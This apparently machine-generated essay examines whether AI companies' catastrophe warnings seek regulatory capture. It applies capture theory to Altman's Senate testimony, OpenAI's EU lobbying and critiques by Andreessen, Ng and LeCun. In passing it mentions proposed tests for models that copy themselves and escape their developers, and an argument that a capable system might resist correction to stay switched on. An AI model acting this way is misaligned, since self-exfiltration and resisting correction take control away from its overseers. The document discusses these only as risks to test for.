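# The charge that AI catastrophe warnings are a bid for regulatory capture

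## What regulatory capture means and how the charge can be tested

Regulatory capture usually means regulation that serves the regulated industry, or some firms in it, at the public's expense. Scholars in the United States developed the idea largely from the history of railroads, airlines, trucking and oil. Since 2023, investors, scientists and government officials have applied the idea to artificial intelligence (AI). Several leading AI companies tell the public that the technology they are building could cause mass death or escape human control, and ask governments for rules.

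The charge is that AI companies, and groups that depend on funding from people with a stake in those companies, warn of catastrophe so that lawmakers will regulate. The resulting rules would, critics say, cost the established companies little and keep smaller competitors out.

People who argue about this often conflate three claims. The motive claim is that those who warn of catastrophe do so for commercial gain, and either exaggerate the danger or do not believe in it. The effect claim is that the requested rules would protect established firms, whatever anyone believes about the danger. The network claim is that funders with a stake in an AI company pay for the organisations that demand regulation.

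The motive, effect and network claims each need different evidence. Testing the motive claim requires finding out what people believe, usually from private documents or from how they behaved when acting on their stated beliefs would hurt their interests. Anyone with some knowledge of the market can check the effect claim against the text of a bill. The network claim requires records of grants and shareholdings, plus some reason to think that the money changed what the recipients said. Even if all three claims are true, the warning could still be correct, just as fire is a real danger even though smoke alarm makers profit from talk of it.

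### The economics behind the charge

The economic theory of regulatory capture starts with George Stigler's 1971 article *The theory of economic regulation*, which argued that, as a rule, regulation "is acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily ...". Stigler was disputing the view that governments regulate mainly to protect the public. He listed four things an industry can seek from the state: cash subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products (butter producers would like to suppress margarine), and fixed prices. He thought an industry would usually prefer entry control to cash, because a subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of it. One of his examples of entry control was the Civil Aeronautics Board, the American airline regulator, which had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since the board's creation in 1938.

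A small industry can win such favours at the expense of a large majority because each voter loses too little to make learning about them worthwhile. The industry has a great deal at stake and can offer a political party votes and resources. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, applies this reasoning to technology, arguing that concentrated benefits and diffuse costs will skew technology-specific laws in favour of companies like Google and Facebook, so legislators should mostly leave new technologies to general law.

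Two details in Stigler's article make it harder to use against AI rules. He accepted that some regulations are onerous for the industry, though he treated them as exceptions. He also found that small firms tend to get more from politics than they would from the market. When the federal government allocated oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refiners received a quota equal to 11.4% of their daily input and the largest 3.8%. A law that exempts small AI developers looks more like those quotas than like a barrier to entry.

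Later scholars have qualified the theory. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", and an anniversary essay in ProMarket recommends reading the article but puts overclaiming first among its weaknesses. The economist Sam Peltzman offers a milder version, summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), in which rules that do good on balance can still hurt competition. A large company can prove to the Food and Drug Administration that a new drug is safe and effective far more easily than a small innovator can, and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 drove many smaller banks out of business. This version is probably the most useful one for AI, since a safety rule could both reduce a real danger and shelter incumbents.

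Stigler said little about people who want a rule because they think it is right. Bruce Yandle gave them a role in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Yandle, an economist, had gone to Washington in 1976 to review proposed federal regulations. He expected businesses to fight the costly ones, but some did not, and a few feared he would get those regulations scrapped. He explained this by analogy with laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobbied for those laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they gained customers when the stores were closed. Yandle thought such efforts succeed best when there is a large public concern to address, as there was with alcohol.

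The theory does not require the Baptists to be insincere or the two groups to meet. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle called it "perhaps novel but crude". It is cruder still when applied to AI, because a company that warns of catastrophe may be acting as both Baptist and bootlegger. The investor Marc Andreessen nonetheless assigned both roles in the AI debate in 2023.

The free-market think tank R Street makes the effect claim in Yandle's terms, and grants that many AI safety advocates are sincere. It argues that the resulting compliance costs still fall most heavily on small firms and firms that do not exist yet, just as if the industry had lobbied directly. It also gives a reason incumbents might want this: quality-adjusted prices for generative AI have fallen by about 80% since 2023, and the technical lead has passed among five or six companies, with another ten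 close behind. Firms under that pressure may well seek protection from the state. But R Street names no company that lobbied for any particular bill, so its argument establishes that firms have an incentive to seek regulation, not that any of them did.

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains how a firm can profit from a rule that it must itself obey. If the firm raises its competitors' costs, they cut their output, and it can then raise its price or take their customers. It can gain this way at once, whereas a firm that tries to ruin competitors by underpricing them loses money now in the hope of a monopoly later. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

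In their model a dominant firm sets the price and a fringe of small firms follows. The dominant firm chooses its output x and the strength a of some cost-raising strategy so as to maximise its profit,

p·x − C(x, a), subject to x = D(p) − S(p, a),

where p is the price, C the dominant firm's own costs, D what consumers demand and S what the fringe supplies. A stronger strategy may raise C, but it shrinks S and leaves more of the market to the dominant firm. The strategy pays if, at the old level of output, the price rises by more than the dominant firm's average cost. Say that a rule adds $3 a unit to the small firms' costs and $1 to the leader's, and that the market price goes up by $2. The leader now earns $1 more on every unit. If the price goes up by only 50 cents, the leader loses 50 cents on each.

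How much a rule can raise prices depends on whether customers have alternatives, and if demand is perfectly elastic, the gain disappears. If buyers of AI services could switch to foreign models or models that anyone can download, and the rule didn't cover these, an incumbent that had lobbied for it might have to pay for compliance without being able to charge more.

### A worked example

Most versions of the effect claim rest on compliance costs. In the hypothetical figures below, a safety law requires every AI developer to write a risk plan, hire outside auditors and staff a reporting office, which costs $10 million a year regardless of the developer's size. In the last column, the law applies only to developers with revenue above $500 million, the threshold that California's SB 53 uses for its heaviest duties.

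| Developer's yearly revenue | Burden if the law covers everyone | Burden if the law starts above $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 20% of revenue | nothing |
| $500 million | 2% | nothing |
| $501 million | 2% | 2% |
| $47 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |

Without a threshold, the smallest firm's burden relative to its revenue is 940 times the largest firm's. Critics of AI regulation usually have this disparity in mind, and they are right about laws that have no threshold.

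With the threshold, the $50 million firm pays nothing and gains a small cost advantage over the giant. The firm just above the threshold bears the heaviest burden relative to its revenue, about 94 times the giant's. A firm just below it has a reason to stay there, since another million or two in revenue would bring a $10 million bill. So a threshold protects start-ups but exposes mid-sized challengers, who may be the competitors an incumbent worries about most. Whether a cost of 2% of revenue would stop such a challenger depends on its margins and its investors' patience.

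The example assumes that the cost is fixed. If it grew with the number of models a company releases or the number of people who use them, the percentages would be closer together. The example also assumes a revenue threshold, whereas many proposals have used the computing power needed to train a model. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, objects to computing-power thresholds because the frontier keeps moving. In a few years, a threshold that only the richest laboratories reach today will cover many more models, including some from smaller firms that may be unable to comply. Ball would regulate the company instead of the model.

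Compliance costs do not capture the full burden of some duties. Ball notes that anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can remove its safeguards, often with very little computing. The developer of an open-weight model, one whose weights are public, therefore cannot promise that the safeguards will stay on, and often cannot monitor how people use the model. A legal duty to do these things might require a few engineers at a closed developer and amount to a ban for an open one. Such a duty closely resembles the product standard in Salop and Scheffman. Compliance costs also understate the effect of a licensing requirement, since a regulator can refuse a licence to an applicant who could easily afford the paperwork.

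### How much evidence a finding of capture needs

The legal scholar David Freeman Engstrom (2013), in *Corralling Capture*, called capture a much-abused idea and asked for more rigour in its use. Carpenter and Moss (2014), a political scientist and a historian, make the fullest attempt to supply that rigour in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. They define capture as a result or process in which regulation consistently or repeatedly moves away from the public interest and toward the industry's. The shift must also happen "by the intent and action of the industry itself", a condition that casual accusers leave out.

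Carpenter and Moss hold that anyone who claims capture has to show three things: a model of the public interest definite enough for others to prove it wrong, a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry, and deliberate action by the industry that was effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. A motive or a benefit is not enough, because a rule can suit some firms through coincidence or error, or as a by-product of serving the public. Carpenter and Moss think the old Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest to meeting the full standard in American history, but even there they find it hard to prove that the industry caused the shift.

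This standard of proof may be too high, because companies rarely write down an intention to cheat the public. Carpenter and Moss concede that they may miss some real cases, but they accept this because they believe false diagnoses are currently far more common than missed ones.

The model of the public interest is the hardest of the three requirements to meet for AI, because it depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Someone who puts the chance at one in ten will see a strict licensing regime as a proportionate safeguard that incidentally burdens small firms, while someone who thinks the danger is imaginary will see only the burden. They could agree on every fact about who lobbied whom and still disagree about whether it was capture. If the legislature never passed the rule, policy did not shift, and an accuser can show at most an attempt at capture.

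What to do about a captured rule depends on how strong the capture is. Carpenter and Moss distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be with no regulation or an entirely new scheme, from weak capture, in which special interests reduce a rule's benefit without eliminating it. Later in the same volume, they suspect that most regulation suffers from weak capture and that strong capture is much rarer. Anyone who argues that there should be no bill because incumbents shaped it therefore has to show strong capture.

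### Weak rules, or none

Stigler and Yandle wrote mostly about firms that want rules. Carpenter and Moss point out that an industry can also capture government by weakening rules, blocking their enforcement or abolishing them, and they call this corrosive capture. One of their examples is preemption, the use of federal law to override state law. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking regulators ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the federal thrifts and national banks they supervised. Carpenter and Moss think much, if not most, discussion of capture in recent decades has really been about cases of this sort.

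Some writers on AI use "capture" mainly in this sense. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for signs of capture in 100 news articles and found that it was most often accompanied by the arguments that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that it is against the national interest. Their count describes press coverage, not how much capture there is, but policy specialists interviewed by other researchers have also worried about weak regulation. Under this wider meaning, an AI company does not clear itself of the charge by fighting a safety bill. The same is true of investors who fund campaigns against regulation while accusing others of capture, since they too have money at stake in what the law says.

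### Five tests

Few political accusations would fully meet Carpenter and Moss's standard, but five questions help separate strong ones from weak ones.

The main test of the effect claim is whom the rule binds. The rule's text shows where the threshold lies, whether the costs are fixed, whether a developer needs permission before it can begin, and whether an open-weight developer could comply at all. This test does not help test the motive claim, because a sincere person can draft a lopsided rule. An advantage for incumbents does not prove capture either. The economist Roger Noll, whom Carpenter and Moss quote with approval, observed that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some.

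Another test is to check who lobbied for and against specific bills. Calling for "regulation" in general commits a company to very little, while a bill has definitions, deadlines and penalties. If the largest companies fight a bill that critics describe as a gift to them, either the critics or the companies have misjudged what serves the companies' interests. Carpenter and Moss argue that firms can unite behind deregulation more easily than behind a barrier to entry, which hurts some firms in the industry. A real entry barrier should therefore split the industry, with the firms likely to benefit supporting it.

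A company's support for a bill is still ambiguous, because the company may want to head off something worse or may already do what the bill requires. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large firms stopped asking for changes to the federal cotton dust standards once they had met them, and presumed that they had come to value the standards as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, the difficulty of changing American law, or broad public support for the standards would explain the silence equally well. Opposition is ambiguous too, since a company can oppose a bill to get a weaker one.

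The best evidence on motive, when anyone can get it, comes from comparing what a company says in public with what it says in private. If an executive tells the public that AI may be catastrophic but tells colleagues that this is nonsense, that confirms the motive claim. A mismatch about regulation is weaker evidence. When an executive praises regulation in public and then sends a lobbyist to amend a bill, that shows the executive's view of the bill, and perhaps a lack of candour, but the executive may still be afraid of the technology.

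A vivid document can be misleading evidence of capture. In an 1892 letter, the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the railroads could make good use of the commission. Scholars have repeatedly quoted the letter as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss observe that it proves only that one man with a stake in the outcome predicted it. Consistent statements don't rule out self-interest either, because people easily come to believe what benefits them and will then say the same thing in public and in private.

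A fourth test is whether people with no stake issue the same warning. If scientists who would gain nothing from a rule, or who dislike the companies, describe the same danger, then commercial interest cannot be the whole explanation of the warning. This test doesn't settle the companies' own motives, since Yandle's bootleggers profited from the support of sincere Baptists. Nor does it settle whether the warning is true, because disinterested people can all be wrong. It is also hard to establish that someone has no stake, because grants, consulting fees, shares and reputations all count, and the network claim is that insiders pay the apparent outsiders. Carpenter and Moss allow that activists can also capture a regulation, for instance if they value safety more than the public does and bend the rules to suit.

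A final test is what the person gave up to issue the warning. Someone who gives up a salary, shares or a product launch in order to warn offers better evidence of belief than someone whose warning also advertises how powerful their product is. But people and companies can also accept a loss because they expect to gain from it. Salop and Scheffman cite an analysis of an industry-wide wage contract that raised costs for the dominant firms but raised them more for their labour-intensive smaller competitors. The test should therefore weigh what the person or company lost against what they expected to gain, which outsiders can seldom work out. Someone who gave up nothing may still be sincere, since many people who worry about AI have nothing in particular to give up.

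## OpenAI's 2023 Senate testimony and its proposal for licensing

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the United States should consider licensing the most powerful AI models. His company had released ChatGPT less than six months earlier. He testified alongside Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had founded AI companies and become a well-known critic of current AI. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large corporations ever coming to the Senate to plead for regulation. Stigler's theory of regulation makes the request less surprising, since a licence restricts entry to an industry.

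### What the three witnesses wanted

Altman's warning was fairly vague. As Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, records the hearing, the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, read out Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that he might have had jobs in mind. Altman replied about jobs. Marcus then told the senators that unemployment was not Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had still not said what was. Altman answered that he feared the industry would do significant harm to the world, and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". He did not mention extinction. Blumenthal had given him an ideal opening to frighten Congress and he did not take it, which counts a little against the idea that he was exaggerating the danger to get a law. (He may also have had customers to think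 of.)

Altman became more specific when Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three rules they would adopt if they were in charge. He proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. He also proposed safety standards built around tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape from its developer's computers. A developer would not be allowed to deploy a model that failed these tests. Finally, he wanted independent experts to audit the results, so that nobody would have to rely on the company or the agency alone.

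In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a crucial threshold of capabilities, along with incentives to comply. Registration can be little more than filling in a form, so the written proposal allowed a much lighter rule than the one he described to Kennedy.

Montgomery asked Congress to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Under IBM's plan, which she called precision regulation, the strictest rules would cover the riskiest uses. Companies would have to assess how their high-risk systems might affect the public, including by testing them for bias. She did not think a new agency was necessary, which Senator Lindsey Graham found hard to believe. She later told Senator Cory Booker that she could imagine a need for one.

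Marcus wanted at least as much regulation as Altman did. He proposed a safety review before wide deployment, like the Food and Drug Administration's review of drugs, and an agency that would monitor products after release and could recall them. But in his opening statement he also complained that OpenAI had drifted from its original mission and was now largely beholden to Microsoft, its main investor. So people could want strict advance review without wanting to protect OpenAI, though a company seeking protection from competition would still welcome their support, as bootleggers welcome Baptists in Yandle's account.

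Carpenter and Moss's argument implies that a real entry barrier should divide an industry, and IBM and OpenAI did disagree over licensing. But IBM sold to businesses and had no consumer chatbot, so each company may have proposed the rule that suited its own products.

### The exchange about capture

Late in the hearing, Senator Peter Welch asked what could go wrong with a new agency. Altman said it might slow American companies so much that China made faster progress, or impose burdens that a company like OpenAI could handle but a smaller one could not. He said regulatory pressure should fall mostly on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders. Marcus agreed and added another danger, which he called "regulatory capture". He worried about rules that would look like action but do nothing except keep out "the little players".

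In this exchange, the senators directed their suspicion mostly at the proposed agency. Nobody accused Altman of anything, and Marcus said that Altman's sincerity about his fears was obvious to someone sitting next to him. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said that agencies usually end up under the control of the companies they are supposed to watch, and suggested letting injured people sue AI developers instead. That would avoid the entry barrier, because developers would not need permission in advance, but Marcus objected that litigation can take a decade. Blumenthal warned that rules can help big companies get bigger, and that the companies would easily outmaneuver any agency that lacked money and scientists.

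Altman told Kennedy that he held no equity in OpenAI and earned only enough for health insurance. If so, he was not trying to raise the value of his own shares, which is the simplest version of the claim about his motives. OpenAI, however, needed a great deal of capital and had taken billions of dollars from Microsoft, so the company could still have had a financial motive. Critics could also cite his answer to Booker, who asked whether it was dangerous for so few companies to be able to build frontier models. Altman said there were dangers but also benefits, because there would be fewer companies to keep an eye on.

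### How a licence keeps competitors out

Senators also discussed duties lighter than licensing. Blumenthal suggested scorecards and something like nutrition labels, which would show users how far they could trust a model and what had gone into it. Altman called this a great idea. Under a labelling duty, a developer can build and sell a model without waiting for approval, provided it publishes the label, and the regulator has to act if the label is false. A licence requires an official's approval first, so any delay hurts the developer.

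Suppose a start-up has raised $60 million and spends $5 million a month, which gives it a year to find customers. A disclosure duty that costs $1 million uses up about six days of that year. A nine-month licence review uses up $45 million before the first sale, even if the paperwork costs nothing. An established rival waiting for approval of its next model still earns money from the models it already sells.

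Officials can also attach conditions to a licence or refuse it, as the Civil Aeronautics Board did with new trunk airlines, and investors may find it hard to predict these decisions. The licence Altman proposed would have covered development as well as release, so a newcomer might have needed permission before it had a model to demonstrate.

The effect of licensing would also have depended on who wrote the standards. Before releasing GPT-4, then its newest model, OpenAI had spent more than six months testing it and had brought in outside experts, including the Alignment Research Center, which evaluated the model's ability to act autonomously. Altman told Hawley that the company wanted to build on the standards it had used for GPT-4. If a regulator had adopted those standards, OpenAI would have met most of them already and its competitors would have had to catch up.

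OpenAI also kept its most powerful models' weights within the company and Microsoft, and sold access through its own service, where, Altman wrote, it could watch for misuse and act on it. The developer of an open-weight model often cannot do this. An agency that revokes a licence also cannot retrieve a model that people have already downloaded. A cautious agency would therefore have reason to refuse open-weight developers at the start, which makes the effect claim strong for them.

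A licence could still be a good idea. If a model could help someone create a new pathogen, a label that discloses this is not much use. Graham compared AI with nuclear power, where a company needs a licence before it can build a plant. A licence also exposes the incumbent to the risk of being put out of business, which a disclosure duty usually doesn't. When Graham said that the agency should be able to do this to a developer, Altman replied that it clearly should. A company that only wanted protection from start-ups could have asked for a rule that put it at less risk.

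### Who would have needed the licence

Altman addressed the worry about small firms before most of his critics raised it. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked him to define what the law should cover, he said it should not stop small companies, open-source models or researchers working at a smaller scale, although some rules might still apply to them. He thought the easiest threshold to set would be the amount of computing power that goes into a model, but he would have preferred one based on what a model can do. When Ossoff pressed him for examples of such capabilities, he suggested manipulating people's behaviour or beliefs and helping to create new biological agents.

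This kind of exemption works only if small developers stay below the threshold. Earlier in the hearing, Marcus had cited then-unpublished research in which opinionated chatbots changed their users' views. A threshold based on the ability to persuade might therefore have covered models already on the market, possibly including open ones.

The biological threshold is narrower, but Ball's objection to computing-power thresholds applies to it too, because any fixed capability gets cheaper to reach. Altman (2025), in *Testimony of Sam Altman*, told the Senate that the cost of using a given level of AI capability falls about tenfold every twelve months. If training costs fall at a similar rate, start-ups would soon need licences too. That may be the right result for safety, since a model's danger doesn't depend on who trains it. But the exemption would then protect small firms only temporarily,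 and the promise to spare them would conflict with the purpose of licensing.

Altman also told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licence was meant for models approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely, AI that can handle complex problems in many fields at a human level, and not for models with the capabilities of 2023. He said getting there might take a long time. The licence would therefore have placed little burden on OpenAI at first.

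Altman rejected a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which would have taken effect sooner than licensing. Marcus and thousands of others had called for the pause in an open letter. Altman said that the letter framed the issue wrongly and that safety tests mattered more than a set period of time, but he also said that OpenAI had no plans to start training GPT-5 in the next six months. What he gave up at the hearing is therefore little evidence for or against his sincerity.

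### The lobbying over Europe's AI Act

A month after the hearing, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) described documents that TIME magazine had obtained from the European Commission through freedom-of-information requests. The documents concerned the European Union's draft AI Act, which placed strict duties such as transparency, traceability and human oversight on "high risk" systems.

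In June 2022, three OpenAI employees told Commission officials they were worried that the law would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk. That September the company sent officials a seven-page white paper and argued in it that GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT, was not a high-risk system by itself, though people could use it for high-risk purposes. It asked them to drop an amendment that would have classed generative AI as high-risk if its output could pass for authentic human work, and argued that a duty to label AI content would be enough. It also wanted to exempt uses such as drafting job descriptions and drafting exam questions for a person to review.

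OpenAI got much of this. The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023, before final negotiations, did not contain the amendment. It set a shorter list of requirements for foundation models, which are powerful systems trained on large amounts of data. OpenAI told TIME that it had supported making these a separate category.

Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights told Perrigo, "They got what they asked for." She accused OpenAI of using the public benefits of AI to hide its financial interest in weaker rules. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another digital-rights group, complained that OpenAI asked politicians for regulation and boasted of its safety measures, but said no when anyone proposed making those measures a legal minimum. OpenAI replied that it had commented at policymakers' request, that the draft had changed substantially since then, and that it supported the EU's goal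 of safe AI.

Chander and Leufer were describing corrosive capture, and the white paper is poor evidence that OpenAI wanted a barrier to entry. OpenAI's influence is also hard to judge, since Google and Microsoft had lobbied for looser rules too. Both wanted the strictest duties to fall on companies that apply AI to high-risk purposes, which are often smaller than the companies that build the models. Lobbying for lighter regulation can therefore also shift costs onto smaller firms.

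The dates weaken the accusation of double-dealing, because the June meeting and the white paper came before ChatGPT's release. In the other contact Perrigo describes, in March 2023, OpenAI demonstrated the chatbot's safety features. Altman came closer to contradicting himself later in May 2023, when he told reporters in London that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He soon said the company had no plans to leave.

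OpenAI asked Brussels for light rules on the models it was already offering, and asked Washington for strict rules on models that nobody had built. Someone could honestly hold both positions if they thought present models were fairly safe and future ones might not be. A company that wanted its obligations to begin later could also take both positions. The claim about motive most needs evidence that OpenAI's staff privately thought the catastrophic risks were imaginary, and nothing in Perrigo's account of the documents suggests that they did.

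### The Senate testimony of May 2025

Altman testified to the Senate again on 8 May 2025, this time before the Commerce Committee, at a hearing about winning the AI race. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, noted a marked shift in his stance. When the chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how harmful it would be if America copied the EU and created a "heavy-handed prior approval" process for AI, Altman said, "I think that would be disastrous." He wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, should set AI standards, he said this could be helpful but he didn't think it was necessary.

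In his written testimony, Altman did not ask for licensing or a regulatory agency. He discussed safety in one short passage and wrote much more about AI's benefits and the data centres and energy it would need. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, contrasted this with 2023, when he had mentioned AI safety dozens of times, but noted that the later hearing was about competition with China. She also noted that half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left by the previous summer.

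Cruz's question was loaded and specified no threshold, so Altman could say that he had rejected something broader than his own proposal. But a licence to develop and release a model is a form of prior approval, and Altman did not suggest an exception for the most capable models.

His forecast makes it harder to explain why he stopped asking for licensing. In 2023 he had wanted licensing for the approach to AGI, whenever that came. In 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI during President Trump's time in office, which would end in less than four years, in January 2029.

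When Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no, and that some policy was good. He added that the more he had learned about how the world works, the more he feared that policy could go too far. He may have sincerely changed his mind about regulation, and he could have done so while remaining as worried about the technology as before.

### Two readings of the reversal

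OpenAI may never have much wanted the licence. Asking for it in 2023 was easy, because the burden lay in the future and the senators were pleased. Blumenthal told the witnesses that he sensed a genuine willingness to take part. The following year OpenAI opposed an actual safety bill, California's SB 1047, and by 2025 Altman had stopped asking for a licence. On this reading the 2023 testimony was public relations. That is a serious criticism, but it doesn't fit well with the charge of regulatory capture, which assumes that OpenAI wanted the licence as a way to hold back competitors. Critics who cite the reversal as proof of insincerity have to give up part of that charge.

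OpenAI's defenders can use the same facts to argue that a company seeking a barrier to competitors would have kept asking for one. Competition had grown by 2025, and Altman told Cruz that the American lead over China was not large. Incumbents facing more competition should want protection more.

This defence is weaker than it looks, because a purely self-interested company might also have wanted the barrier in 2023 and dropped it in 2025. An American licence would do little to stop customers abroad from using DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose open models Senator Ted Budd raised at the 2025 hearing. Salop and Scheffman's strategy is no longer profitable when buyers have such an alternative. Altman also said that OpenAI would release an open model of its own that summer, which gave it a reason to oppose rules that burden open developers. In addition, the committee's chairman was openly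 hostile to prior approval.

In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, the blogger thezvi guessed that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood. This explanation requires no plot and is compatible with almost any private opinion Altman might hold about catastrophe. It also fits both hearings, because the senators in 2023 wanted to hear that they should act, while the chairman in 2025 wanted to hear the opposite. OpenAI pushed for mandatory national AI safety rules in September 2026, Reuters reported.

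Congress did not create the proposed licensing agency, so there was at most an attempt at capture. An accuser would need to know what OpenAI's executives told one another in spring 2023 about how a licence would affect their competitors to establish even that.

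## The 2023 dispute among investors and AI scientists

Three weeks after Altman's Senate hearing, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), published an essay that turned the senators' worries about capture into a general accusation. In October 2023, two prominent AI scientists, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, made similar accusations, and LeCun named the executives he meant. The three men differ over who is insincere, so evidence that refutes one accusation may not refute the others.

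### Andreessen's essay

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) borrows Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers but sets them in 1920s Prohibition. His Baptists sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity. His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from start-ups and open source. He thinks the bootleggers usually win because they are cynical and the Baptists are naive, and that they can win even when the Baptists are right.

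This is mainly the effect claim, but Andreessen names no AI company or AI bill in the passage on bootleggers. His main example is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", and after which the same banks grew much larger. The example shows that the law did not shrink the banks, but to show capture, Andreessen would also need evidence that the banks shaped the law and grew because of it. Confino (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies'*, reported that Andreessen repeated the argument on his firm's podcast that July. When Confino asked which big companies Andreessen meant, a spokesperson for the firm declined to give examples.

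Andreessen also makes a version of the network claim, writing that people who take a salary or grants to "foster AI panic" are probably bootleggers, and he links to universities and research groups. Alan Jacobs, who annotated Andreessen's essay, followed the link to Stanford and objected that the researchers there had described many benefits of AI along with some concerns. If being paid is enough to discredit a warning, almost nobody who studies AI risk professionally could count as disinterested.

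Andreessen concedes that attacking people's motives isn't enough, and he also argues that the danger is imaginary. He says that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and that it is not alive and has no goals, so the fear that it will decide to kill people is a category error. He also complains that believers cannot say what would falsify their prediction. This second objection is better than the first, because the usual argument for the danger does not require AI to be alive, as *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) explains. It requires a very capable system with a badly specified objective. Such a system might resist correction, because staying switched on and acquiring resources would help it achieve almost any objective.

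In the full essay on a16z's site, he does accept one of the risks people worry about, that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm. But he thinks existing criminal law and defensive uses of AI are the right response.

Andreessen's remedy would suit his business. He wants "no regulatory barriers to open source whatsoever", and wants start-ups to compete without government protection for larger firms. His firm invests in AI start-ups, and he was an early investor in Facebook and a board member of its parent company, Meta. Jacobs complained that Andreessen never asks about his own motives, although he will earn more if AI succeeds. But Andreessen also wants the big AI companies to build as fast as they can, so he is not asking for rules that would hold back his firm's larger rivals.

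### Ng and LeCun

Ng co-founded Google Brain, an AI research team at Google, and teaches at Stanford, where Altman was once his student. He told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies would "rather not have to try to compete with open source", so they were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". In LinuxInsider's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI*, he said lobbyists had used this fear as a weapon to argue for laws that would badly damage the open-source community.

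Ng attacked two ideas, that AI could cause extinction and that burdensome licensing would make it safe. He told the newspaper that together they produced the "massively, colossally dumb idea" of licensing AI, which he said would crush innovation. SiliconANGLE (2023) noted that he favoured "thoughtful regulation". He stated the motive claim most clearly, saying that companies created the fear to avoid competition. He didn't name the companies or offer any private document or inside account of what their executives believed. He also had a stake in the outcome, because he runs AI Fund, which builds and finances AI start-ups.

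In a post quoted by Futurism, LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying" and of attempting regulatory capture of the industry. He addressed the post to Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, three scientists who had warned about AI. He did not accuse them of lying, but he thought their "fear-mongering" gave the corporate lobbyists ammunition. This casts the scientists as Baptists and the executives as bootleggers.

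According to The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*, LeCun feared that regulating open-source AI would let a handful of American and Chinese companies control the technology, with grave consequences for democracy and cultural diversity. So he too was asking governments to base policy on a large future danger. He also complained of lobbying, and OpenAI had lobbied in Brussels, but for lighter duties on its own products.

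LeCun's employer, Meta, had a commercial reason to agree with him. It was giving away the weights of its Llama models, and The Decoder suggested that Meta might want them to become a standard platform, as Google's Android is for smartphones, and earn money from services built on top. The same article argued that LeCun could have worked anywhere, so his statements should reflect his own beliefs. That is reasonable, but it would also excuse most of the people he was accusing, who could have found other work just as easily. Later evidence supports his sincerity a little better. The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* noted that he was reportedly preparing to leave Meta when he accused Anthropic of using questionable studies to stoke fear.

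### Why open-weight models were the competitor at risk

All three accusers said that the companies wanted protection from "open source", by which they mostly meant open-weight models. These models limit what a closed developer can charge. Suppose a closed developer charges $10 for text that costs it $2 in computing. Any company with the right hardware could run a comparable open-weight model and sell the same amount of text for $3, without having paid to train the model. The closed developer would then have to cut its price or offer something better. In Salop and Scheffman's terms, open-weight models increase what the fringe can supply at each price, and a rule against publishing weights would remove that added supply.

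Customers have described the same effect. In July 2026 Michele Catasta, the president of the software company Replit, told *Fortune* that Chinese open-weight models could "apply some price pressure", and that this would be welcome given how much companies were spending on AI (*Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, 2026).

In 2023 OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, explained why the company had become more secretive about its models. He said that "the safety side is not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" (quoted in Fortune, 2023), but added that it would at some point be quite easy to do a great deal of harm with such models. His admission helps the accusers because it shows that safety was not the main reason OpenAI kept its own work closed, but it does not show that OpenAI wanted the law to stop others from publishing theirs.

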